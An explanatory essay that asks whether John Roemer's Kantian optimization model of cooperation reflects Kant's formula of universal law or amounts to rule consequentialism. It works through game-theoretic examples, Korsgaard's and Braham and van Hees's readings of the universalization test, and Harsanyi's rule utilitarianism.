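# Is Kantian optimization Kantian, or a form of rule consequentialism?

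## What is Kantian optimization, and why is its name disputed?

Kantian optimization is a model of cooperation from economics. A Kantian optimizer chooses the action she would like everyone in her situation to take, judging the result by her own preferences. The Yale economist John Roemer developed the model from the 1990s on. He named it after Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, because he took it to express Kant's supreme principle of morality, the categorical imperative. Some economists and philosophers doubt that the name fits. Critics think Roemer has come closer to describing rule consequentialism, a moral theory Kantians usually count as a rival.

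Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, traces the idea, which is older than its name, to the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont. In 1975 Laffont described an economy of identical people who each decide how much to give to a public good by assuming that everyone else will give the same. Together they provide the efficient amount without a tax. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, finds the same mathematics in "superrationality", the idea that identical reasoners must reach identical answers, and in theories of team reasoning, where a player asks what "we" should do.

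### Games and Nash equilibrium

Roemer states his idea in the language of game theory. A game is any situation in which each person's result depends on the others' actions as well as her own. To describe one, a theorist lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff under every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that represent preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes more. They need not stand for money, and a player who cares about other people can have payoffs that rise with theirs. A combination of actions, one for each player, is called a profile.

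The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. These are the payoffs in the version that Istrate uses, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Player 1 does better by defecting in either case, and the same is true for player 2. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

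A game with more players and more actions shows the same problem on a larger scale. Ten people hold 10 units each and decide how many to put into a common pot. An organizer triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, whatever each of them gave. If player $i$ gives $x_i$, her payoff is

$$V_i = 10 - x_i + \tfrac{3}{10}(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{10}).$$

A player gets back only 0.3 of each unit she gives. If all ten players give the same amount $x$, each ends up with $10 + 2x$, which ranges from 10 if they give nothing to 30 if they give everything. If one player gives all her units while the other nine keep theirs, she ends up with 3. If she keeps all her units while the other nine give all of theirs, she ends up with 37 and each of them with 27.

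Economists usually predict behaviour in such games with the concept of Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by changing only her own action. Writing $E_i$ for player $i$'s action and $E_{-i}$ for everybody else's, the condition is

$$V_i(E_i, E_{-i}) \ge V_i(E_i', E_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } E_i'.$$

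The prisoner's dilemma has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect. The ten-person game also has one, in which nobody gives anything. Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, calls choosing as players do in a Nash equilibrium "autarchic", because each player treats the others as a fixed part of her surroundings and does the best she can. Both equilibria are Pareto inefficient, which means that some other combination of choices would leave at least one player better off and none worse off, and in these games some other combination would make every player better off.

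### Why Roemer changes the optimizing and keeps the preferences

People do cooperate in situations like these, and economists have two standard explanations. The first is that people who meet repeatedly cooperate because they fear being punished in the next round if they defect. But if everyone knows which round will be the last, nobody has a reason to punish anyone in it, so nobody has a reason to fear defecting in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so cooperation fails from the start. The second explanation, from behavioural economics, adds something to the players' preferences, such as a taste for fairness or a "warm glow" from giving. If the glow is large enough, cooperating becomes the Nash equilibrium of the altered game.

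Roemer (2019), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, finds both fear of punishment and the warm glow inadequate as explanations of cooperation. Many people recycle although nobody sees whether they do, so fear of punishment cannot fully explain why they cooperate. The warm-glow explanation, he thinks, reverses cause and effect. He enjoys it when his daughter grasps the quadratic formula, but that is not why he taught it to her. He proposes instead that cooperators have ordinary preferences and optimize differently. Roemer (2012), in *Kantian optimization*, sets this out as a grid, with self-interested and other-regarding preferences along one side and Nash and Kantian optimizing along the other. Behavioural economists vary the preferences, whereas Roemer varies the way people optimize. All four combinations are possible, so a Kantian optimizer may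 or may not be an altruist.

In a game where the players are alike, the Kantian optimizer asks which action she would most like all of them to take. If everyone's answer is the same action $E^*$, the profile in which all take it is a simple Kantian equilibrium:

$$V_i(E^*, E^*, \dots, E^*) \ge V_i(E, E, \dots, E) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } E.$$

The payoff function $V_i$ is the same as in Nash's condition, but the player compares different alternatives. A Nash optimizer considers changing only her own action, with the others' actions fixed, while a Kantian optimizer considers changing everyone's action together.

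In the prisoner's dilemma she therefore compares only the outcomes in which both players do the same thing. She gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so she cooperates. She ignores the payoffs 3 and 0 because they arise only when the players act differently. In the ten-person game she chooses the $x$ that maximizes $10 + 2x$, so she gives all ten units. She does not do this for the sake of the other nine. Roemer compares cooperation to two people building a house that both will live in. Each needs the other's labour, but neither has to care whether the other has shelter.

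A Kantian optimizer sometimes defects. Suppose players may randomize, and each cooperates with the same probability $p$. With the payoffs in the table, each player's expected payoff is $1 + p$, so certain cooperation is best. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, each player's expected payoff becomes $1 + 3p - 2p^2$, which reaches its maximum of 2.125 at $p = 3/4$. A Kantian optimizer in this second game defects a quarter of the time, because she would like everyone to do so. Roemer derives the general formula for such cases and uses it against the behavioural economists, who would have to find a preference that produces exactly this probability as a Nash equilibrium. A wish to maximize the sum of all payoffs does produce it, but this approach works in general only for symmetric games, in which the players' positions are interchangeable.

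That equivalence also makes his theory hard to test in the simplest cases. A thoroughgoing altruist in the ten-person game would also give all ten units, since each unit she gives up adds 3 to what the group receives. An observer could not tell her from a Kantian by the contributions alone. Roemer conjectures that experiments will show that cooperators are not trying to maximize the total.

His mathematical results are firmer. A game is strictly monotone if each player always gains when others do more, or always loses when they do. In any such game a simple Kantian equilibrium is Pareto efficient among the outcomes the players could reach, even though no player aims at efficiency. To prove this for the case in which others' contributions help, suppose some other profile left nobody worse off than the Kantian equilibrium, where everyone gives $E^*$, and left somebody better off. The player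 who gives most in that profile would gain if everyone else rose to her level, so she would rather that all gave her amount than that all gave $E^*$. (If all were already giving the same, whoever was better off would have that preference.) But $E^*$ is by definition the common action that every player ranks highest, so no such profile exists.

All of this assumes that the others reason in the same way. A Kantian who gives everything among nine Nash optimizers ends up with 3, when she could have kept 10. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) analyses a two-person public-good game in which a Kantian meets a Nash optimizer. In its standard version, the Kantian does worse than either player would if both were Nash optimizers, and her partner does better. Roemer accepts this. He says that the Nash action is the rational one in a true one-off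 encounter, and that the Kantian question becomes natural where experience or custom has given people reason to trust each other. He suggests that some people are conditional Kantians who, for example, recycle once they see that enough of their neighbours do.

### When the players differ

Simple Kantian equilibrium requires everyone to agree on the best common action, and people in different positions often don't. Grillo gives an example with two people, one with an income of 1 and the other with an income of 3. Each divides her income between a public good and private consumption, and her payoff is the total amount of the public good multiplied by what she keeps for herself. If both had to give the same amount, the poorer would want it to be 0.5 and the richer would want 1.5, which is more than the poorer has. Because they disagree, there is no simple Kantian equilibrium.

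Roemer's answer is to universalize a change of action. A fisher on a shared lake who thinks of fishing 5 per cent longer asks how she would like it if everybody fished 5 per cent longer. In the one-sentence definition of Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, a profile of contributions is in equilibrium if no player would like all players to alter theirs by the same multiplicative factor. He now calls this a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, and the formula, as Roemer (2018) presents it, amounts to

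$$V_i(E_1, \dots, E_n) \ge V_i(rE_1, \dots, rE_n) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } r \ge 0.$$

In Grillo's example, the profile in which the poorer person gives 0.5 and the richer gives 1.5 passes the Kantian test. If both contributions change by a factor $r$, the poorer person's payoff becomes $2r(1 - 0.5r)$ and the richer person's becomes $2r(3 - 1.5r)$. Both are largest at $r = 1$, so neither person wants to scale everyone's contribution up or down. The result is Pareto efficient, but the poorer person's payoff is 1, less than the 1.5 she would get at the Nash equilibrium, where she gives nothing and the richer person gives 1.5. Grillo considers this a serious limitation because he thinks cooperation should benefit everyone who takes part.

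The multiplicative condition is also more permissive than it looks. A profile in which nobody gives anything always passes, because rescaling it changes nothing and so nobody can prefer the change. Roemer notes this and claims efficiency only for profiles in which every contribution is positive. In the ten-person game, even a lone defector can be part of a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if, like Sloev and Lianos, we consider only rescalings in which nobody gives more than they have. If nine people give everything and the tenth gives nothing, then at factor $r$ the nine get $10 + 17r$ each and the tenth gets $10 + 27r$. Everybody wants $r$ as high as possible, but it cannot go above 1 because the nine have no more to give. The profile is therefore an equilibrium, in which the defector gets 37, and it would still be one if he gave a single unit. The simple version rules out both cases because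 it admits only profiles in which everyone does the same.

A person can also imagine everyone adding or subtracting the same amount of effort, instead of multiplying it by the same factor. For example, a hunter in a band that shares its catch equally might ask how she would like it if everyone took a two-hour nap. Roemer shows that adding or subtracting a common amount leads to an efficient result for such a band, and multiplying does not. Multiplying does lead to an efficient result for fishers who each keep their own catch. He thinks the simple Kantian question comes naturally to people. He doesn't claim the same of the more elaborate ones, which he recommends as rules that a community could adopt.

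### The objection to the name

Roemer's case for calling any of this Kantian rests on his reading of the categorical imperative. In 2012 he took it to allow an action only if "the world would be better (according to one's own preferences)" with everyone acting that way. With this parenthesis, the ranking of worlds depends on whatever preferences the agent has. Whether this is a good reading of Kant would matter little if Kantian optimization only described how some people behave, but Roemer also says that his results support the view that it is "the right way of thinking about morality". An academic journal devoted a symposium to the theory after he set it out in a book, *How We Cooperate* (2019). The contents list in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *New issue EJPE now available* includes a paper by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees with the pointed title "Kantian Kantian Optimization".

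The objection is that Roemer keeps only the word "universal" from Kant. Kant's formula of universal law requires people to act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will as a universal law without contradiction. A maxim is a principle that usually states an action, its circumstances and its end. Rule consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it accords with the code whose general acceptance or observance would have the best consequences, impartially assessed. Roemer's cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma compares the payoff if both players cooperate with the payoff if both defect, and picks the action with the higher payoff. She never looks for a contradiction. Grillo therefore judges the economists' approach to be closer to rule consequentialism than to Kant. Istrate calls the connection with Kant's ideas "quite loose" and mentions rule utilitarianism, the best-known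 form of rule consequentialism, as another possible reading. Both make the point in a footnote without developing it, so the objection still needs an argument.

Such an argument has to settle what the agent universalizes, by what test, and by whose standard of value. In the ten-person game she universalizes a number of units, and Roemer, in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, has accepted that his theory selects actions while Kant's imperative concerns maxims. She tests each number by comparing payoffs. If everyone gave nine units, each would have 28, and she rejects nine because ten would bring 30, even though a world in which everyone gives nine is coherent. She judges by her own payoff, which is also a problem for the critics' label of rule consequentialism, since a rule consequentialist has to count everyone's good. In the two games with identical players,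 both standards lead to the same action, because the common action that is best for one is best for all. They differ in Grillo's example with two incomes, where the richer person, judging by her own payoff, would have both give an amount that the poorer one does not have.

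## What does Kant's formula of universal law test?

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes maxims from laws. A maxim is the principle on which a particular person acts, which may reflect her ignorance or inclinations, while a law is the principle on which every rational being ought to act. The formula of universal law tests whether a person could will her maxim as such a law.

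Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, sets out the procedure that the philosopher John Rawls and several of his students drew from Kant's text. It comes to this:

1. State the maxim in the form "In circumstances C, to do A, because P", where P is the point of the action.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone in those circumstances does the same.
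3. Check for a contradiction in conception. The maxim fails if such a world is inconceivable, or if the agent's own plan would be bound to fail in it.
4. Check for a contradiction in the will. The maxim fails if such a world would defeat an intention that every human agent is bound to have.

A person may act on a maxim that passes both checks and must not act on one that fails either. A single action fits many descriptions, so the result can depend on how she states her maxim. Timmons calls this difficulty "notorious" in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*.

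What matters is whether she can will the law, and not whether she would like it. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, explains why personal taste cannot settle this. Kant thought that everyone must reach the same conclusions about duty, and people's desires differ, so "can will" has to mean "can will without contradiction". Roemer's version, in which each person ranks worlds by her own preferences, has no such restriction. (John Stuart Mill suspected that Kant's test weighs consequences after all.)

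### The lying promise and the refusal to help

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money. He knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. His maxim is to borrow money when short of it and promise to pay it back, although he knows he won't. Kant allows that this might suit the man's whole future welfare, but asks whether it is right. To find out, the man imagines his maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone in need makes such promises. That law "would make impossible the promise and the end one might have in making it", because nobody would believe the promises. The maxim therefore fails the contradiction in conception test. Kant links this kind of failure with strict duties, which allow no exceptions to suit our inclinations.

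Millgram doubts the factual premise, because he thinks widespread deception doesn't always destroy trust. He points out that airlines publish schedules they know they can't keep, yet passengers go on believing them and are upset when their flights are late. A Kantian could accept this and let the moral conclusions depend on the psychological facts, or say that rational people ought to stop believing once lying is common, whatever real people do. Millgram thinks the second answer is closer to the spirit of Kant, who was concerned with how people ought to reason.

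In another example, a man who is doing well sees others struggling. He does not want to take anything from them or help them. Kant concedes that the human race could survive if everyone lived like this. He even thinks it would do better than if people chattered about sympathy but cheated each other when they could. The maxim therefore involves no contradiction in conception, but Kant still rejects it because the man will sometimes need other people's help, and by willing this law he would deprive himself of any hope of getting it.

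In Millgram's fuller version of the argument, rational agents set themselves goals but can't know today what all their later goals will be. Given what human beings are like, some of those goals will need help that nobody has contracted to give, such as lifting the other end of a kitchen table or giving directions to a stranger. In a world without help, these plans would regularly fail, and nobody who cares about being an effective agent can consistently will such a world. The duty that follows is wide, meaning that people must help sometimes but may choose when and whom to help.

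In this passage, Kant judges a world of universal indifference to be better than a world of hypocrites. But this comparison does not affect his verdict that the man may not will the world of universal indifference.

### Three readings of "contradiction"

Kant says the maxim of making a lying promise contradicts itself when universalized, and interpreters disagree about what he means. Korsgaard sorts their proposals into logical, teleological and practical readings. She thinks Kant's language supports each of them in places and that he may not have noticed the differences.

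On the logical reading, the universalized maxim describes something impossible. If everyone in need made false promises, the practice of promising to repay would die out. The man therefore has to imagine a world in which he and others like him make these promises even though the practice no longer exists.

On the teleological reading, a maxim fails the test when its universal form contradicts a purpose in nature. Promising exists to create trust and make cooperation possible, and universal false promising would keep it from serving that purpose. H. J. Paton, the main defender of this reading, took the standard to be a systematic harmony of human purposes. To condemn the lying promise, he had to assume that such a harmony requires people to trust each other's promises.

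On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends, the contradiction is between the man's purpose and the law he wills. If false promises were the standard way to get a loan, lenders would stop accepting them, and his own promise would not get him the money. He therefore wills a law that would defeat his own plan.

The lying promise fails the test on all of these readings, but their results differ for actions that don't depend on a social practice. Korsgaard, adapting an example from Paul Dietrichson, considers a maxim of killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. Killing remains possible however many people act on this maxim, so there is no logical contradiction. Dietrichson hoped to rule out such maxims with the contradiction in the will. Korsgaard replies that this assigns them to the wrong kind of duty, since the duty not to murder a child is strict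 and the law may enforce it.

The teleological reading seems better suited to actions like killing, because it assigns purposes to instincts as well as to practices. Kant argues against suicide in this way. He says self-love has the function of preserving life, so a nature in which it led people to destroy themselves would contradict itself. But a person who wants to die does not need the instinct of self-preservation to work properly, and may not care whether it exists. Unless something commits him to nature's purpose, he can will that both the instinct and its purpose disappear.

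Korsgaard's main argument for the practical reading comes from Kant's account of means and ends. Kant held that whoever wills an end, so far as she is rational, also wills the necessary means in her power. To will an end and refuse the means is therefore a contradiction in practical reasoning. The lying promiser relies on the principle "if you want ready cash, make a false promise" while willing a world in which it is false.

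The same idea answers an objection of Hegel's. Hegel said that a world without deposits or promises involves no contradiction, so Kant must be assuming that we want them. Korsgaard answers that Kant only needs to assume this about the man in the example, who wants promises to exist because he is about to use one.

Her reading also explains both tests with one kind of contradiction. In a contradiction in conception, the law defeats the purpose stated in the maxim. In a contradiction in the will, it defeats a purpose that belongs to the will as such. Korsgaard suggests that the will's general effectiveness and its freedom to adopt new ends are such purposes. But Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, considers the logical reading more faithful to Kant's text.

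### The free rider's maxim

In the ten-person public-good game, a free rider's maxim might be: "When others contribute to a common pot, I will withhold my contribution in order to gain from what they give." If the other nine contribute all their units, she ends up with her own 10 units plus 27 from their contributions, for a total of 37. If everyone acts on her maxim, nobody contributes, so she keeps her own 10 units and gains nothing from the others.

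On the practical reading, this is a contradiction in conception. Korsgaard says that the test forbids "actions whose efficacy in achieving their purposes depends upon their being exceptional", and free riding is such an action. Kant says that when people break a duty, they want the opposite of their maxim to remain the law, with an exception for themselves. Free riding also fits this description, because the free rider needs a rule of giving that binds the other nine.

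The logical reading gives a less certain result, because ten people can all keep their units at once. A logical contradiction appears only if we describe the action as free riding, which is impossible when the pot is empty, or if we add that the organizer would close the scheme, just as lenders would stop accepting promises. On the teleological reading, her maxim fails if the purpose of the pot is to benefit everyone, but she may answer that this was never her purpose. Even on the practical reading, the result depends largely on her aim. If she only wants to keep her ten units, she can do so in a world where everyone withholds, so there is no contradiction in conception.

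The verdict depends little on the payoffs. Suppose the organizer halved the pot instead of tripling it. If everyone gave $x$, each would end up with $10 - 0.5x$, so a Kantian optimizer would give nothing. The free rider's maxim would still fail, because she would still be trying to profit from contributions that nobody would make if her maxim were a law. A player who also gave nothing, but did so because half of any contribution is lost, could will that everyone do the same, so her maxim would pass.

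### A formal version of the test

Van Hees and Braham (2015) reconstruct the formula with possible worlds and games, using definitions they had given in an earlier talk, *Constructing the Formula of Universal Law* (Braham and van Hees 2012). In their model, each possible world $w$ has a game that specifies the actions open to each person and the outcome $\pi(s)$ of each combination of actions $s$. The set $D_w$ contains the combinations that people can carry out together.

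A maxim assigns two intentions to each world. The action-intention $T_i^w$ is the set of actions by which person $i$ would carry out the maxim in world $w$, and the outcome-intention $A_i^w$ is the set of outcomes she aims at there. To universalize her maxim, we suppose that everyone adopts a similar one. The set

$$M_w = T_1^w \times T_2^w \times \dots \times T_n^w$$

then contains every combination in which all $n$ people act on it.

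A maxim fails the contradiction in conception test if there is some world in which people cannot all act on it together:

$$D_w \cap M_w = \varnothing \quad \text{for some world } w.$$

A maxim that passes this test fails the contradiction in the will test if there is some world in which universal adoption always prevents the outcome the agent intends:

$$\pi(s) \notin A_i^w \quad \text{for some world } w \text{ and every } s \in D_w \cap M_w.$$

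Neither condition mentions what anyone prefers. The agent's intended outcomes form a set, and an outcome either belongs to it or doesn't.

Under these definitions, the free rider's action-intention is to give nothing, and her outcome-intention contains the outcomes in which she gains from other people's gifts. All ten players can give nothing, so her maxim passes the contradiction in conception test. But if all ten give nothing, the pot is empty and she can't gain from other people's gifts, so her maxim fails the contradiction in the will test. On Korsgaard's reading, her maxim would instead fail the conception test. The disagreement matters because Kant treats duties that come from the conception test as strict and those that come from the will test as wide.

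Braham and van Hees then prove that several kinds of maxim always pass, including some that Kant would surely have rejected. One kind is a maxim whose action guarantees the intended outcome whatever other people do. If everyone can act on such a maxim together, it also passes the contradiction in the will test, because the action still achieves its outcome when everyone does it. Their example comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whose strong man would rather endure hardship than accept help. This man can will a world in which nobody helps anyone, so Kant's argument for helping others does not apply to him.

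Another kind of maxim gives everyone the same intended outcomes and permits any action that could lead to one of them. Their example is utilitarianism. Such a maxim passes because at least one combination of permitted actions leads to an intended outcome, which is all the test requires. People who act on it might still fail to coordinate. For example, two friends who want to meet at either of two cafés might go to different ones, but their maxim passes because they could have met.

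A third result, illustrated with ethical egoism, covers people who do their part in an equilibrium and aim at the outcome it produces. If we take Nash equilibrium as the standard, the result applies directly to the ten-person game. A player with this maxim gives nothing and intends the outcome in which nobody gives anything. When everyone does the same, that outcome follows, and she passes both tests. The free rider fails, although he also gives nothing.

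Braham and van Hees consider several responses. Their version of the will test might be too weak, the supposed counterexamples might fail the conception test, or Kantians might have to accept that the will test does not work. In the 2015 paper, they take up "comprehensive Kantianism", which applies the formula to a person's whole system of maxims instead of to one maxim at a time. A refusal to help that passes on its own might then fail when combined with other maxims that cannot succeed without help.

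### Harmless maxims that fail, and harmful ones that pass

The formula can allow wrong maxims and reject permissible ones. For example, someone might want to become a doctor to make a living. If everyone did this, there would be no farmers or builders, and most of the doctors would have no patients. The maxim seems to fail, although there is nothing wrong with becoming a doctor. Braham and van Hees's conception test looks especially vulnerable to such cases, since it rejects a maxim if there is even one possible world in which not everyone can act on it.

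Korsgaard replies that the maxim is incomplete. This person chooses medicine as one example of a profession with certain features she wants, not simply as a means to an income. Stating more of those features brings us closer to the reason that the test should examine. Perhaps she wants useful work that suits her talents. If everyone acted on that reason, people would take up different professions. In the formal model, too, a maxim can prescribe different actions in different worlds, so she need not plan to become a doctor in a world where everyone else already is one.

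F. H. Bradley, a British philosopher who took up Hegel's criticisms, made a similar objection about charity. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor people left to help, so the maxim seems to remove the conditions it depends on. This is easy to answer on the practical reading, because the purpose of helping the poor is to relieve them, and a world without poverty achieves that purpose better.

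A harder case is a commuter who takes the six o'clock train because it is empty. If all commuters did so, it would be full, and her purpose would fail for the same reason as the free rider's. As in the reply about the doctor, a Kantian could restate her maxim as "travel when the trains are quietest", because people who all followed that would spread out over the day. But the free rider could likewise restate her maxim as "withhold only when enough other people are giving", and a Kantian who accepts the commuter's restatement needs a reason to reject this one.

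Most of the wrong maxims that seem to pass the test involve violence. Korsgaard tries to reduce the problem by looking more closely at what violent people want. Suppose someone murders a rival to get a job. If this were everyone's way of getting jobs, the murderer would become a target as soon as he was hired. He has to stay alive to have the job, so the universal law would defeat the purpose in his maxim. More generally, she argues, to want something is to want to be secure in having it, and universal violence removes that security. But a person who kills for revenge wants an immediate result and needs no security afterwards. Korsgaard admits that a contradiction in his maxim is hard to find. She thinks the test works best on the temptation to make an exception of oneself, which she considers the more common form of wrongdoing.

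Millgram raises a different problem by applying the test to the maxim of acting only on maxims that pass it. In a world where everyone followed this maxim, he argues, people would act on policies without exceptions and refuse all requests to bend them. Yet human plans often depend on someone bending a rule. When Millgram needed to unload his bags in Milan, he had to ask a guard to let him stop in a car park reserved for permit holders. If agents need exceptions as much as they need help, the argument against refusing help is also an argument against following the test. Millgram rejects the usual Kantian reply that such cases are not real exceptions, though a guard could indeed follow a more detailed rule that allowed for unloading.

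Such difficulties have damaged the formula's reputation as a practical guide. *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative* (Bagnoli 2021) reports "an overwhelming consensus" that it does not supply the decision procedure many readers expect. Many Kantians now rely on Kant's humanity formula, which requires us to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. This formula easily rules out the revenge killing. Timmons uses both formulas. On his view, the humanity formula identifies the morally relevant features of an action, and the agent then includes those features in the maxim she tests with the universal law formula. Nyholm, in *Kant's universal law formula revisited*, resists the move away from universal law and attributes the standard objections partly to misleading translations and selective attention to Kant's examples.

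### Permission without ranking

On the standard view, a maxim that passes is permissible and one that fails is impermissible. Wolf, in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law as a Test of Causality*, rejects this view because he thinks the formula tests whether a maxim is the cause of an action at all. Even on the standard view, the test yields only permissions and prohibitions. In a note to his translation of Kant, Allen Wood says that universalizability can disqualify particular maxims but cannot establish any positive duty except beneficence. He argues that everyone pursues her own happiness and wants help with it, so morality can require her to hold that aim in a form that everyone could share.

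Others doubt even this exception. In *On a Recent Attempt to Derive Positive Duties*, Kahn criticizes Guus Duindam's attempt to derive duties of benevolence and self-improvement from the formula. *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests* argues that no maxim would be obligatory if these tests were our only standard. A person who gives up the maxim of never helping has not yet adopted a maxim of helping.

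The same limit appears in the ten-person game. Suppose a player's maxim is to give half of what she holds in order to support a pot that benefits everyone. If all ten players act on it, each ends up with 20 and her purpose succeeds, so the maxim passes. A maxim of giving everything for the same purpose also passes, and leaves each player with 30. The test permits both maxims but does not rank them, whereas a Kantian optimizer has to give everything.

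## Does Kantian optimization meet the definition of rule consequentialism?

The Kantian optimizer has to give everything because she ranks worlds in which everyone does the same thing. Rule consequentialists also rank such worlds, but they use the ranking to choose a whole moral code and then judge each act by that code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) names George Berkeley as arguably the first to hold this view. In 1712 he wrote that we frame moral rules for the good of mankind but must always follow them in practice.

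Act consequentialists judge each act by its own results. If breaking a promise would do slightly more good than keeping it, they think it would be wrong to keep the promise, while a rule consequentialist thinks it would be wrong to break it if the best code contains a rule about promises. Most act consequentialists still advise people to live by such rules, because calculating the results of every act takes time and invites mistakes. But they treat the rules as a good method of deciding, not as what makes an act right or wrong. So an economist who recommends asking "What if everyone did this?" is a rule consequentialist only if he also thinks the answer determines which acts are wrong.

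Rule consequentialists differ in how they count everyone's good. The utilitarians among them add up everyone's well-being and give equal benefits equal weight, whoever receives them. Others give more weight to people who are worse off, or also value fairness and equality.

### Complying with a rule and accepting it

Early rule consequentialists asked what would happen if everyone complied with a rule. Many now ask what would happen if people accepted it, which includes effects beyond compliance. When a community accepts a rule against theft, people steal less and also worry less about their property. But someone has to teach the rule to each new generation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a demanding code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it. Teaching the demanding code would take away 7 units of good and teaching the simple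 one would take away 1, so the simple code would do 1 unit more good overall.

These difficulties help rule consequentialists answer the objection that their theory collapses into act consequentialism. If a rule had an exception for every case in which breaking it did more good, people who complied with it would do exactly what act consequentialism requires. But a rule against theft with dozens of exceptions would be hard to learn and easy to abuse, and nobody could rely on it.

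Kantian optimization doesn't include the costs of teaching people a code. In the ten-person game, the Kantian optimizer prefers that everyone give ten units rather than nine because this leaves her two units better off. If teaching people to give ten cost three units more per person than teaching them to give nine, a rule consequentialist who counted these costs would choose the code of giving nine. Kantian optimization is therefore closest to the older kind of rule consequentialism, which assumes that everyone complies.

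### Harsanyi's voters

The economist John Harsanyi formulated this older idea in game theory. He was a rule utilitarian, so he measured the good results of a rule by total welfare. In his model, each act utilitarian chooses the act that will produce the most total welfare, given what she expects the others to do. Rule utilitarians instead commit to the strategy that would produce the most welfare if all of them followed it.

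Richard Brandt and David Lyons argued that act and rule utilitarianism are equivalent. Harsanyi (1977), in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, replied that a moral code affects people's expectations and incentives, for example when they decide whether to rely on a promise. He also argued that act and rule utilitarians would coordinate differently even without those effects, and used voting to show how.

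In one of Harsanyi's examples, 1,000 voters all favour a measure that will pass only if every one of them votes. Voting is a small nuisance, and the voters can't communicate. He thought that an act utilitarian would vote only if she was "reasonably sure" that the other 999 would, so the measure would probably fail. Rule utilitarians would all vote, because the group does better if everyone votes than if nobody does.

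A blog post, *Consequentialism and voting*, disputes this with a numerical example. Suppose each vote reduces total welfare by 1 unit and the measure is worth 2,000 units to the whole group. If the other 999 members vote, an act utilitarian raises total welfare by 1,999 when she votes too. If any of them stays at home, her vote lowers it by 1. She should therefore vote if there is at least a 1 in 2,000 chance that all the others will. She doesn't need to be reasonably sure of it.

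That chance is small, but if the other voters decide independently, each must be about 99.2 per cent likely to vote to produce it. A commenter on the post noticed that act utilitarians could get stuck at this level, where each is indifferent between voting and staying at home. About 992 people would then turn out each time, and the measure would almost always fail. Rule utilitarians can waste their efforts too. If illness or forgetfulness keeps at least one person at home in more than half of all votes, a group that always tries to vote loses more than it gains.

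A Kantian optimizer also votes, because if the measure is worth 2 to each person, she gets 1 if everyone votes and 0 if nobody does. Roemer applied his own theory to a voting problem in 2010. Harsanyi's utilitarians fit into Roemer's grid of preferences and ways of optimizing. An act utilitarian is a Nash optimizer with impartial preferences, and a rule utilitarian who assumes that everyone will take the same action is a Kantian optimizer with impartial preferences. The objection to Roemer's label is stronger here than in Grillo's and Istrate's footnotes, because a Kantian optimizer who is thoroughly impartial is a rule utilitarian of this kind.

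### Why they agree in symmetric games

In a symmetric game, even a selfish Kantian optimizer makes the same choice as a rule utilitarian. If all $n$ players take the same action $x$, each gets the same payoff, $v(x)$. The Kantian optimizer looks for the $x$ that makes $v(x)$ as large as possible. A rule utilitarian who considers only rules that tell everyone to take the same action looks for the $x$ that makes the total, $n \cdot v(x)$, as large as possible. The number of players is fixed, so the same action is best for both:

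$$\arg\max_x \, v(x) = \arg\max_x \, n \cdot v(x).$$

In the ten-person game, for example, both standards require everyone to give ten units. Someone who cared only about the worst-off player would choose the same amount, because everyone's payoff is $v(x)$, so the lowest payoff is also $v(x)$. An observer who saw all ten players give everything could not tell which of these standards they had used.

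This result supports the rule-utilitarian reading that Istrate mentions. But it covers only rules that give everyone the same role, and it fails if the players' actions affect outsiders. An example in Maniquet's *Comments on John Roemer’s first welfare theorem of market socialism* (2019) shows why. Suppose ten people have 150 units each and a charity for the very needy has to raise 100. Each donor values every unit the charity receives, up to 100, at 0.3 of a unit of her own. If all ten give 10 units, each loses 10 and gains the equivalent of 30, so a Kantian optimizer gives 10.

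Now suppose the donors care less and value each unit the charity receives at only 0.05. If all of them gave 10, each would lose 10 and gain the equivalent of 5, so a Kantian optimizer gives nothing. A rule utilitarian would still tell them to give, because the ten donors would lose 50 between them while the people the charity helps would gain 100. The donors are all in the same position, but the needy are not players in the game, and a Kantian optimizer counts their welfare only as far as she cares about it.

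A group can use Kantian optimization at the expense of outsiders. If identical sellers each ask what price they would like all of them to charge, they choose the price a cartel would set. A rule consequentialist would also count the customers' losses, which in the standard economic analysis are larger than the sellers' gains.

Kantian optimization and rule consequentialism can also differ in how they handle ties. If two common actions are equally good, Kantian optimizers may choose different ones and do badly. Istrate shows that when $k$ players choose at random among $r$ equally good actions, their expected payoff can shrink by a factor of up to $r^{k-1}$. With three players and two actions, the factor is 4, because all three choose the same action only a quarter of the time. Some rule consequentialists break such ties by choosing the code closest to the morality people already have. Roemer's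 definition includes no tie-breaker, though Kantian optimizers could adopt one.

### When two players want different laws

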